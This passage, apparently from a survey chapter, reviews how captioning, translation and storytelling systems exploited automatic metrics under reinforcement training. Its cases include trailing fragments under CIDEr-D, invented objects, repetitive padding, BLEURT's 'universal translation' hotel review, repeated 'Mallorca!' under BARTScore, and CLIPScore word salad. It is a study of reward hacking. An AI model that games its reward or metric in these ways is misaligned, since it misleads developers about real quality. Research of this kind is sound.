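This exploit was possible before CIDEr-D. Trimming the endings also lowered BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR, so captions scored higher on all of these metrics with the fragments than without them. A developer who used them as held-out metrics would have concluded that the fragments improved the captions. Clipping did not prevent this because it only limits repetition beyond what the reference contains, and references also contain phrases like "with a".

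Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by counting the end of the caption as a word. With an end marker in place, "with a" followed by the marker becomes a three-word sequence that no reference contains. They reported that this removed the fragments completely. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, later tested the fix by training four copies of a network with the marker and four without:

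| Training | CIDEr-D on test images | Captions ending in fragments |
|---|---|---|
| With the end marker | 128.9 | None |
| Without it | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| Without it, fragments trimmed afterwards | 127.3 | None |

The fix produced captions that scored higher on CIDEr-D than those whose fragments were trimmed afterward. Leaving the marker out of either the reward or the n-gram statistics brought fragments back.

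Many researchers nevertheless left out the end-of-sequence marker. Hu and colleagues classified 25 captioning systems, mostly by reading their code, and found that 12 used the marker, 8 omitted it and 5 could not be classified. In their experiment, omitting it raised the score by about 2 points on average, while the best published score had risen by only 1.8 points between 2019 and 2020. Groups that knew about the problem therefore had to choose between a competitive score and complete sentences. Hu and colleagues released a tool, *SacreEOS*, that lets researchers declare which convention they used.

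Guo and colleagues tried another repair, restricting the policy instead of changing the score. During training, the network could choose only words that continued a sequence found at least five times in the human captions. This cut its choices at each step from over 9,000 words to 56 on average, and no fragments remained. On the MS COCO server, the restricted system scored 104.7, lower than the self-critical system's 109.3. But in 1,000 comparisons, people preferred the restricted system's captions 400 times and the self-critical system's 251 times, with 349 ties.

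### Invented objects

Captions can also be fluent and complete but wrong about the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR to count objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. It covers 80 kinds of object and maps synonyms onto them, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears either in the dataset's object labels or in a human caption. There are two versions:

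CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

The researchers compared five networks before and after self-critical training on CIDEr. The last three use attention, which lets a network focus on different parts of the image as it generates the caption.

| Network | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIRₛ before | CHAIRₛ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
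| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for every network, but the three with attention also invented more objects. TopDown had the largest gain in CIDEr and the largest increase in captions with invented objects. For Att2In, the increase depended on how the network chose its captions. The figures in the table come from beam search, which keeps several partial captions and looks for the most probable complete caption. When the trained Att2In instead took the most likely word at each step, its rate was 10.8%, the same as before training.

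Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. In one of their examples, a caption describing a woman on a cell phone sitting on a bench scored 0.87, although the picture has no bench. A caption without the bench scored 0.54. Either "sitting" raised the score more than "bench" lowered it, or the extra phrase happened to match the references. The most commonly invented object was a dining table, often after "sitting" or "on top of". A policy rewarded for matching typical descriptions is likely to gain by mentioning objects that usually go with a scene, whether or not they are in the picture.

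Captioning models mentioned objects that weren't in the image before anyone trained them on CIDEr-D, and the older metrics were poor at detecting this. None of CIDEr-D's guards addressed the problem, because the metric doesn't use the image. Training on CIDEr-D made the problem worse in some networks. Rohrbach and colleagues did not train on plain CIDEr or BLEU, so their results don't show whether CIDEr-D was a worse target than those. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also found that self-critical training made models score higher and invent more objects.

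CHAIR adds information that CIDEr lacks. Adding a score for the absence of invented objects to CIDEr raised its correlation with human ratings of individual captions from 0.282 to 0.321. Researchers still use CHAIR to test models that describe images, as in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025). But a policy trained on CHAIR alone could get a perfect score by mentioning no objects. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) warns that shorter answers generally get better CHAIR scores because they have fewer chances to be wrong, and its experiments also report how many of the real objects each model mentions.

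### Loss of variety

Different people describe the same photograph differently, and Wang and Chan examined whether captioning models could do the same. They generated ten captions for each of 5,000 images and used CIDEr to measure the similarity between every pair of captions for the same image. From these similarities they computed a diversity score that is 0 if all ten captions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The score correlated at 0.62 with human ratings of diversity.

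The ten captions sampled from a conventionally trained network were nearly always completely different, but many were inaccurate or clumsy. After the same network had trained on CIDEr, its ten captions were almost always the same, and its vocabulary shrank drastically. Human captions were between the two networks' in diversity and much more accurate than the conventional network's.

*Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019) traces the loss of variety to the training objective. Self-critical training maximises the average score of single captions, so it moves probability towards whatever scores best, and the reward gives no credit for variety. The same would happen with BLEU or METEOR, though CIDEr probably strengthens the effect because it gives the highest scores to the most typical description. The problem therefore predates CIDEr-D,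 and no change to a formula that grades one caption at a time can fully prevent it. It is also doubtful that this counts as an exploit, since each caption may be good by itself.

Wang and Chan got closer to human captions by mixing the conventional training loss with the CIDEr reward. The conventional loss keeps the network close to what people write, much as a KL penalty keeps a chatbot near its starting point. They also tried adding a reward for captions that distinguish an image from others. A moderate amount slightly improved both variety and accuracy, but a large amount moved the exploit to the new reward, and the network repeated distinctive words. *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (2020) found that changing how a trained network selects its words could not undo the harm to diversity from CIDEr training.

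### CIDEr-R: loosening the length penalty

CIDEr-D's length penalty suits MS COCO, where captions average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) applied it to #PraCegoVer, a collection of Instagram images that users had described in Portuguese for blind readers. Each image has one reference, and the references average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8.

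Networks trained on CIDEr-D with this data repeated themselves because of the length penalty. One described an aerial photograph as "foto aérea aérea aérea" and mentioned "casas" (houses) six times. A good 15-word caption for a 38-word reference is 23 words short and keeps less than 0.1% of its score. Padding it to 32 words raises that share to 61%, more than 900 times as much. Clipping denies credit for the repeated words and lowers the cosine similarity, but this loss is tiny compared with the gain from padding.

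This is overcorrection, because the penalty lowers the scores of good short captions as well as the long repetitive ones it was designed to stop. The penalty also brought back the repetition. Vedantam and colleagues had foreseen that a system might pad captions this way, but their solution, clipping, was too weak once caption lengths varied widely.

A hand-made example shows the same problem without any training. The 22-word reference describes a bird on a cow's back beside a dog and another bird. CIDEr-D gave 12.5 to "A cow and a dog on a street" and 201.1 to a nonsense string, about as long as the reference, that begins "A bird sitting on the on on on cat". The nonsense string shares more phrases with the reference, and the length penalty reduces its score by only 1%, compared with 93% for the sensible but much shorter caption.

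CIDEr-R makes the length penalty relative to the length of the reference:

Pen_L = e^(−(l(c) − l(s))² / l(s)²)

The 15-word caption now keeps 69%. A separate penalty, Pen_R, handles repetition by comparing how often each word occurs in the caption and in the reference. CIDEr-R multiplies the cosine by Pen_R^0.8 · Pen_L^0.2, so length has only a small influence. In the cow example, it scores the sensible caption slightly higher, at 133.2 against 129.6. However, dos Santos and colleagues built 15 such tests, and CIDEr-R ranked the better caption higher in only 4, compared with 1 for CIDEr-D.

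They also trained the same type of network on each metric. SPICE, which checks objects and relations, was not available for Portuguese.

| Dataset | Reward | CIDEr-D | SPICE | METEOR | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | CIDEr-D | 120.5 | 21.1 | 27.7 | 36.5 |
| MS COCO | CIDEr-R | 116.2 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 35.9 |
| MS COCO subset, one reference, more varied lengths | CIDEr-D | 97.9 | 22.7 | 16.7 | 11.0 |
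| MS COCO subset, one reference, more varied lengths | CIDEr-R | 93.5 | 23.5 | 15.6 | 9.5 |
| #PraCegoVer | CIDEr-D | 4.7 | – | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| #PraCegoVer | CIDEr-R | 3.3 | – | 5.0 | 0.7 |

On ordinary MS COCO, where the old penalty worked, training on CIDEr-R made every other metric worse. With one reference and more varied lengths, it improved SPICE, but METEOR and BLEU-4 still fell. They also fell on #PraCegoVer, though some of that decline may reflect length alone, because both metrics penalise short captions. The researchers argued from sample captions that CIDEr-R was the better target there, but nobody rated the trained networks' output. The samples show less repetition, but they aren't reliable descriptions. For a photograph of three named women in a bookshop, the network trained on CIDEr-R generated a caption that said "Bárbara", who is not one of them, was sitting in a library with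 a girl.

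## SPICE and SPIDEr: scoring meaning, then adding fluency back

CIDEr compares wording, so a caption that mentions a bench missing from the image can outscore one that doesn't. In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) proposed comparing the facts that captions state. They wanted to correct a measurement flaw in the common metrics, which all depended on shared n-grams.

The SPICE paper gives examples of captions that BLEU scores too high and too low. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe very different pictures, but they share the phrase "standing on top of a". With the first as the reference, the second gets a BLEU score of about 0.42. "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same picture, but they have no words in common and score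 0.

### From captions to facts

SPICE turns a caption into a list of facts in three steps:

1. A dependency parser, which is a program that finds the grammatical links between words, analyses the sentence. It finds, for example, that "young" describes "girl".
2. Hand-written rules convert these links into a scene graph, a network of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Numbers count as attributes, so "two women" becomes the object "woman" with the attribute "two".
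3. SPICE breaks the graph into tuples of one, two or three elements. The tennis-court caption gives six: (girl), (court), (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis) and (girl, on top of, court).

It does the same for the references and merges their graphs into one. Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or are synonyms in WordNet. A tuple with one wrong element earns nothing. The score combines precision P, the share of the caption's tuples that match, with recall R, the share of the references' tuples that the caption covers:

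SPICE = 2PR / (P + R)

The giraffe caption now scores 0 against the tennis-court caption because the two share no tuples. The kitchen captions get some credit because WordNet lists "veggie" and "vegetable" as synonyms. Like CIDEr, SPICE uses the references but not the image.

### Agreement with human judges

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on the 15 entries in a 2015 captioning competition, plus a set of human captions. SPICE's correlation with human judgements of overall quality was 0.88, compared with 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. Only SPICE ranked the human captions first, while METEOR ranked them fourth and CIDEr seventh. With only 16 data points, the placement of the human captions probably accounts for much of SPICE's lead. SPICE was also the only metric that tended to score detailed captions higher.

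On individual captions, SPICE had only a small advantage. Its rank correlation with human scores on one dataset was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr, 0.42 for METEOR, and 0.73 between human raters. METEOR did better when one caption in a pair came from a person and the other from a machine, picking the one people preferred 94.2% of the time, compared with 87.5% for SPICE.

In a short section on "gameability", the paper warned that a system could game SPICE with captions that list objects, attributes and relations but ignore grammar, because the metric assumes that captions are well formed. The researchers mentioned that a fluency term based on how unexpected each word is, given the words before it, could be a patch. They left it out because they preferred a simple metric that is easy to interpret, but wrote that a carefully tuned ensemble of metrics would probably model human judgement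 best.

### Training on SPICE alone

The exploit appeared within months in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, where Siqi Liu and four colleagues at Oxford and Google took a conventionally trained captioner and trained it further on SPICE. Their policy gradient method scored each word by completing the caption several times from that point and averaging the completions' scores.

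The captions became long and repetitive. For a photograph of a fire engine, the system described a double-decker bus and continued "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". *Optimization of image description metrics using policy gradient methods* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, has more examples. All six published captions from SPICE training are 30 words long, the length at which the researchers cut off the output, and several stop mid-phrase. A caption for a photograph of an umbrella in a field adds a person and a kite, which none of the five human captions mention.

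The formula helps to explain both the length and the inventions. If M is the number of matching tuples, C the number in the caption and N the number in the references, SPICE can be rewritten as

SPICE = 2M / (C + N)

Adding a tuple that has probability p of matching raises the expected score if p is more than half the current score. Captioners typically score around 0.2 on MS COCO, so a guess with a little more than a 10% chance of being right is worth adding. The references together contain many more facts than one short caption can cover, which keeps both the score and the threshold low.

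Under the published definition, repeating a fact does not lower the SPICE score, because the tuples form a set and a second "bus on the street" changes neither M nor C. However, *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) reports that SPICE allows duplicate tuples, in which case repeating a correct fact would raise precision.

### Two criteria for a good metric

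Liu and colleagues concluded that a captioning metric has to meet two criteria:

1. Captions that people consider good get high scores.
2. People consider the captions that get high scores good.

In their view, SPICE meets the first criterion but not the second. Correlation studies mainly test the first, because their texts come from people and ordinary systems. SPICE did not yet exist when the 15 competition entries were built, so none had trained on it, and the sample contained none of the endless captions that SPICE overrates. Testing the second criterion requires human ratings of output optimised for the metric.

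### SPIDEr and the mixture of older metrics

Their patch was to add CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight and call the sum SPIDEr. SPICE would keep captions faithful to the content, and CIDEr would keep them fluent. For comparison, they also trained the captioner on a mixture of the older metrics, weighted so that each had roughly the same influence:

0.5 · BLEU-1 + 0.5 · BLEU-2 + BLEU-3 + BLEU-4 + CIDEr + 5 · METEOR + 2 · ROUGE-L

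The MS COCO server gave these scores, multiplied here by 100:

| Training target | CIDEr-D | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional training) | 94.7 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| BLEU-4 | 96.6 | 24.9 | 55.0 | 34.6 |
| CIDEr | 99.5 | 24.9 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Mixture | 101.3 | 25.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| SPIDEr | 100.0 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 32.2 |

The mixture beat SPIDEr on every metric shown, but human raters scored SPIDEr's captions higher. The researchers generated captions for 492 test images and had three raters grade each one as bad, okay, good or excellent, with the majority deciding. Conventional training produced captions that were at least okay for 38% of the images. *ACES* (2024) reports that SPIDEr improved on this baseline by 10.56%, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 49%. The mixture was about 4 points behind SPIDEr, a difference unlikely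 to be due to chance (p = 0.014). In a separate check, raters judged 87% of human-written captions at least okay.

In another experiment in the 2016 version, the researchers gave the captioner the output of an image-tagging program and trained it on SPIDEr again. CIDEr-D rose from 100.0 to 104.2, as did the other metrics, but raters judged the captions, if anything, slightly worse (p = 0.09). For a photograph of a man on a bicycle pulling a dog in a cart, this captioner wrote "a man riding a dog on a back of a truck".

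### What the SPIDEr experiment left open

The example captions leave little doubt that SPIDEr stopped the endless repetition, although nobody counted repeated phrases. The human ratings show that SPIDEr was a better target than the mixture, but not that it was better than CIDEr alone, because the raters never saw captions from a model trained on CIDEr. *ACES* is therefore wrong to report that SPIDEr outperformed both CIDEr and SPICE in the human evaluation.

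That comparison matters because CIDEr makes up most of the SPIDEr score. *CoNeTTE* (2023) points out that CIDEr-D runs from 0 to 10 and SPICE only from 0 to 1. On MS COCO, a typical CIDEr score is about 1.0 and a typical SPICE score about 0.2, so CIDEr accounts for around five-sixths of the total. Liu and colleagues argued that SPIDEr automatically meets their first criterion because both of its parts do, but CIDEr had ranked human captions seventh in the competition data.

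The grades also combined different faults. Their definitions cover how correctly, specifically and completely a caption describes the main content, and an obviously invented object makes a caption bad. Nobody counted invented objects separately, so they could have become more common while other errors became rarer. The definitions don't cover grammar or repetition, although according to the 2016 version, raters were told to consider fluency. The researchers did not measure variety between captions either.

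### Lists of common objects

A system can also score well on SPICE with short, grammatical captions. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) built a program that recognised only ten very common kinds of object, such as "man", "tree" and "sky", and listed them in sentences of the form "There is a tennis ball, court and person". Measured against the labelled contents of 1,076 images, these lists got a SPICE score of 0.11, while a modern captioner trained to write distinctive captions got 0.10. With 500 kinds of object, the lists scored at least 0.3.

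SPICE gives every fact equal weight, so "tree" counts as much as "gazebo". Wang and colleagues' patch, SPICE-U, adds a score for uniqueness, based on how few images contain each thing mentioned. For a picture of a person, a table and an elephant, SPICE gives 0.5 to both "There is a table" and "There is an elephant", while SPICE-U gives them 0.51 and 0.67. SPICE-U gives "There is a person" 0, because a person is the most common of the three. This looks like overcorrection, since the caption is true and the person may be the main subject.

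SPICE-U agreed with human preferences better than BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR did, but Wang and colleagues did not train a system on it. They used a related method to choose among ten candidate captions for each image, penalizing wording that is common in captions. For one captioner, this raised SPICE-U from 23.7 to 25.3 and reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 8.7% to 7.8%, while CIDEr fell by less than two points. Some of the gains in SPICE-U meant little, as in one caption where the only change was from a "group" of giraffes to a "herd".

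### Fluency penalties

Audio captioning researchers borrowed SPIDEr, and their work exposed the weakness of using CIDEr as a fluency check. *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added the words "and in the" to the caption "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking". SPICE stayed at 0.44 because the extra words don't add any meaning, but CIDEr rose from 0.41 to 0.64 because the reference contains "in the background". Audio researchers calculate SPIDEr as the average of the two, so it rose from about 0.43 to 0.54.

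Optimisation had the same effect on a real system. Mei, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *An Encoder-Decoder Based Audio Captioning System With Transfer and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a captioner on CIDEr and raised its SPIDEr score from 0.270 to 0.292. BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and SPICE also rose. But the captions developed faults that a developer could not have detected from the SPIDEr score. The number containing "in the background" went from 155 to 765, out of 1,045 recordings, while human captions used the phrase for only 302. One caption read "a machine is running and a in the background".

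Zhou and colleagues designed a separate patch for fluency. They damaged correct captions in five ways, for example by cutting off the end or removing a verb, and trained a neural network to detect the damage. If the network puts the probability of an error above 90%, the penalty divides the caption's score by ten. On 723 machine-written captions, the network found 76.4% of those with errors, and 96.8% of the captions it flagged did contain errors. On one dataset, adding the penalty to SPICE raised its agreement with human choices between audio captions from 59.7% to 62.8%. Adding it to a neural measure of sentence similarity, a combination they named FENSE, raised agreement from 79.6% to 85.3%.

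The main audio captioning competition, DCASE, ranked systems by SPIDEr until 2022 and switched in 2023 to SPIDEr-FL, which includes the penalty, according to *Improving Audio Captioning Models with Fine-grained Audio Features* (2023). Because the penalty applies only above a threshold, a caption that the detector rates 89% likely to be faulty keeps its full score. *AVI-Bench* (2026), a current test of models that process sound and video, closes this gap by using a version of FENSE whose penalty grows steadily with the detector's estimate. A policy could still learn to make errors that the detector misses. Zhou and colleagues tested the penalty only on a fixed set of captions and did not train a system against it.

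### Composite rewards for storytelling

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes A Good Story?*, built a reward for visual storytelling, the task in which training on METEOR and ROUGE-L had produced nonsense. They started from three qualities they wanted in a story and wrote a term for each:

- Relevance is a BLEU-style precision for single words and word pairs, with extra weight for those that name objects in the human stories.
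- Coherence is a neural network's estimate of the probability that a sentence follows from the one before it.
- Expressiveness is 1 minus the BLEU score of a sentence measured against the story's earlier sentences, so repeated phrases lower it.

They added the three terms with equal weight and kept the conventional training loss alongside them. Two of the older metrics fell compared with conventional training, BLEU-4 from 14.3 to 12.4 and METEOR from 34.8 to 33.9, but CIDEr rose from 7.2 to 8.6. Crowd workers judged the result more favorably. For each of 500 sets of photographs, three workers compared two stories on each quality. The table gives the percentage of choices for the composite reward, then for the alternative; the rest were ties.

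| Alternative | Relevance | Coherence | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 64.1 / 27.0 | 57.7 / 34.3 | 61.0 / 30.5 |
| Training on BLEU | 74.5 / 17.6 | 72.3 / 18.9 | 71.5 / 19.5 |
| Learned reward from the 2018 storytelling study | 62.2 / 27.6 | 58.7 / 31.3 | 58.6 / 32.4 |

These margins are much larger than SPIDEr's, but the questions closely matched the reward. The instructions defined relevance as covering the main objects and expressiveness as avoiding repetition, and nobody asked workers which story was better overall. Workers may also have answered all three questions from a general impression. They preferred the composite stories on coherence by nearly four to one, although the coherence term gave those stories almost the same average score (12.74) as the BLEU-trained ones (12.40).

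Some odd sentences remained, such as "today was a picture of the military officer". The expressiveness term penalises repetition only within a story, so a policy can reuse a stock phrase in every story it writes, and Hu and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They also didn't train a system on only one or two of the terms, so we can't tell from their results which terms caused the improvement.

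## Learned metrics: BLEURT, COMET and CLIPScore

BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE are hand-written formulas. From 2019, researchers built metrics around large neural networks pretrained on huge collections of text, mainly to fix a measurement flaw, the older metrics' weak agreement with human judgement. Researchers discovered the exploits when they optimised systems against the new metrics.

### From matching words to predicting ratings

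Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, gave an example of the flaw. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in its context, and here it comes from BERT, a language model that learned to predict hidden words in ordinary text. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word on the other side:

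R = average over reference words of the highest cosine similarity to any candidate word

P = average over candidate words of the highest cosine similarity to any reference word

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

The metric needs only the candidate and the reference, and no human ratings go into it.

BARTScore also works without ratings. Yuan and Neubig (2021), in *BARTScore*, treated evaluation as a text generation problem, on the idea that a good text is one that a pretrained model would be likely to write. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the formula for a text of N tokens y and a reference r:

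BARTScore = (1/N) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, r)

Other versions replace the reference with the source text, or measure how probable the reference is given the candidate.

BLEURT learns directly from human ratings. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) fed the candidate and the reference into BERT together, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained the network to minimise the squared difference between that number and a human rating. Ratings were scarce, and one year's training set had only 5,360, so they first trained the network to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, on 6.5 million artificial pairs. They made these pairs by damaging or paraphrasing sentences from Wikipedia, and dropped words from some to prepare the metric for "pathological" output such as empty or truncated text. On translations into English from 2017, BLEURT's rank correlation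 with human ratings averaged 0.625, compared with 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.324 for BLEU.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) designed COMET because existing metrics agreed poorly with people on single sentences and could not reliably rank the best systems. COMET takes the source sentence as input, along with the translation and the reference. It uses XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on many languages, to turn all three into embeddings that can be compared with each other. One version predicts a human quality score from these embeddings, and another learns from pairs of translations that people had ranked.

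CLIPScore evaluates image captions without reference captions. It uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, to produce comparable embeddings of the image and the caption. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero. *CLIPScore* (2021) reported that the metric correlated better with human judgements than CIDEr or SPICE did, although it was weaker on news captions, which require background knowledge.

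### How close a learned metric is to a reward model

BLEURT is built much like a typical reward model. Both are pretrained language models with an added output layer, trained on human judgements. But BLEURT is trained on ratings, which give its scores a fixed scale, whereas a reward model is usually trained on comparisons.

The ranking version of COMET learns from comparisons too. For a source s, a reference r, a better translation h⁺ and a worse one h⁻, its loss is

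max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε) + max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

where d is the distance between embeddings. Training pulls the better translation towards the source and reference until it is closer than the worse one by a margin ε.

The remaining difference between learned metrics and reward models is the reference, but quality estimation metrics, such as COMET's relative COMETKiwi, don't need one. Google's MetricX, a regression metric that predicts an error score from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), can work with or without a reference. Without one, it takes an input and an output and returns a number, as a reward model does. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) makes this comparison in its title.

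### Universal translations

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimised translation systems against the learned metrics one at a time. They first trained conventional systems to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. They then applied minimum risk training, with 12 candidate translations per sentence, and kept the version of each system that scored highest on the metric used to train it. UniTE is a later metric that, like COMET, uses XLM-RoBERTa. The table shows how scores changed for English to German.

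| Metric optimised | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −176.8% | −574.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107.5% | −435.0% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −15.3% | −4.3% |

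(A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.)

For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system trained on BLEURT produced the same clumsy German hotel review instead of a translation, and for another 386 it produced a copy that differed by one capital letter. The review praises the location and the staff twice and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". It scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score well against any reference.

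Training on BARTScore produced a different kind of universal translation. The German-to-English system's most frequent outputs were long repetitions of "Mallorca!". BARTScore has a maximum of zero, so the 92% increase in the table means the English-to-German system covered most of the distance to a perfect score.

Yan and colleagues trace the content of the hotel review to the translation system's training data, which contained many similar reviews. They suggest that BLEURT tolerates it because the translations in its rating data come from the same kind of corpus, but they did not test this by retraining BLEURT without the reviews. Another possible cause is that BLEURT's artificial pairs consist of a sentence and an altered version of it, and its rated pairs consist of two translations of the same source. The network would learn little from either set about fluent text unrelated to the reference.

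They attribute BARTScore's failure to the form of the metric, which gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. Because the formula averages log-probabilities over tokens, repetition can raise the score. Suppose the first "Mallorca!" has a log-probability of −10, but each repetition is so predictable that it has −0.1. Twenty in total average about −0.6, which would beat a sensible translation averaging −1 per token. Training on the reversed version of BARTScore produced universal suffixes, strings that a system could attach to a correct translation without lowering its score.

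BLEURT failed in translation out of English, where training on it made the other metrics fall sharply. In translation into English, training on it also raised COMET and UniTE. BLEURT's published agreement figures are for translation into English, so they are weak evidence about the directions in which it failed. Early in the English-to-German run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT, although BLEU and BERTScore had already slipped.

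BLEURT had worked much better when Freitag and colleagues used it only to select among sampled translations. The selected translation has to be something the system already writes for that sentence, which will rarely be a hotel review. Training, however, can turn a rare output into the usual one. Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse by mixing in the conventional training loss with a weight of 40% to 60%, and also by combining BLEURT with a second metric.

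COMET and UniTE did not collapse in any direction, but BLEU fell every time. The researchers suggest that the systems were moving towards translations that had the right meaning in different words. This may be true, but no people rated the output. The gains COMET and UniTE registered for each other are weak support for this explanation, because both metrics use the same underlying network, and the researchers found that such metrics tend to agree. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a defect that all the metrics share.

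### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found a subtler weakness in COMET when they used it for minimum Bayes risk decoding between English and German, with 100 samples per sentence. Some of the selected translations had a number or name wrong, even when most of the samples had it right. In one, a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970, and in another, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene".

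After a manual check of every apparent number error, about 4.4% of numbers were wrong in translations selected with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, which counts shared character sequences and words. The figure was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on professional translators' error annotations.

Amrhein and Sennrich altered single words in good translations to measure how heavily COMET penalises such errors. On average, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Scores fell further when they compared the altered text with human translations instead of samples, but the penalty for numbers was still less than a fifth of the penalty for nouns.

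This measurement flaw differs from the one behind the hotel review. COMET penalises wrong numbers rather than rewarding them, but so lightly that a sample with a wrong year can still score highest if it is slightly better in some other respect.

The researchers suspected that such errors were too rare in COMET's training data. They added about 61,000 translations with deliberately corrupted numbers and names, roughly 10% of the total, and lowered their human ratings. The table shows, as percentages, how well numbers matched the source and personal names matched the reference. Perfect scores are unrealistic because the automatic check also counts legitimate changes, such as "3 pm" to "15:00", as errors.

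| Selection method | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no metric | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET (2020), retrained with the largest penalty | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

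Retraining helped in all four columns but never enough to beat both of the older metrics. COMET still penalised changing a single digit too lightly. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-RoBERTa represents different numbers, and different rare names, almost identically, which later training may not be able to undo. The retrained metric's correlation with human judgements of whole systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's, so an audit based on that correlation would have missed both the flaw and the partial repair.

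*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) found a similar weakness in COMETKiwi. It tested the metric on 1,850 pairs of English-to-Greek translations, each with one correct translation and one with a planted error. COMETKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 94.5% of all pairs, but in only 72% of those with a wrong date or time. Five general-purpose networks that compare sentence embeddings ranked the correct translation higher in at least 93% of the date and time pairs, though they did worse overall.

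### CLIP as a captioning reward

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) used CLIPScore as a training target because reference captions often mention only the most obvious objects in a picture. The researchers trained a captioner conventionally for 15 passes through MS COCO, then for 25 more with a reward. The last column of the table shows how often another version of CLIP ranked the right image first when given the caption.

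| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional training) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 32.5 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 38.2 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 16.9 | 35.8% |

Training on CLIPScore alone produced detailed captions that broke down into disconnected words. One caption for an airport picture ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match captions with images, not to model language, so a string of relevant words can match a picture very well. These captions identified the right image more often than human captions did (29.5%).

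The researchers also collected human descriptions of the background, objects and relations in 1,000 images and measured how many of the words in those descriptions each caption contained. The broken captions scored higher than those from CIDEr training in all three categories. This check measured recall, so surplus words did not lower a caption's score.

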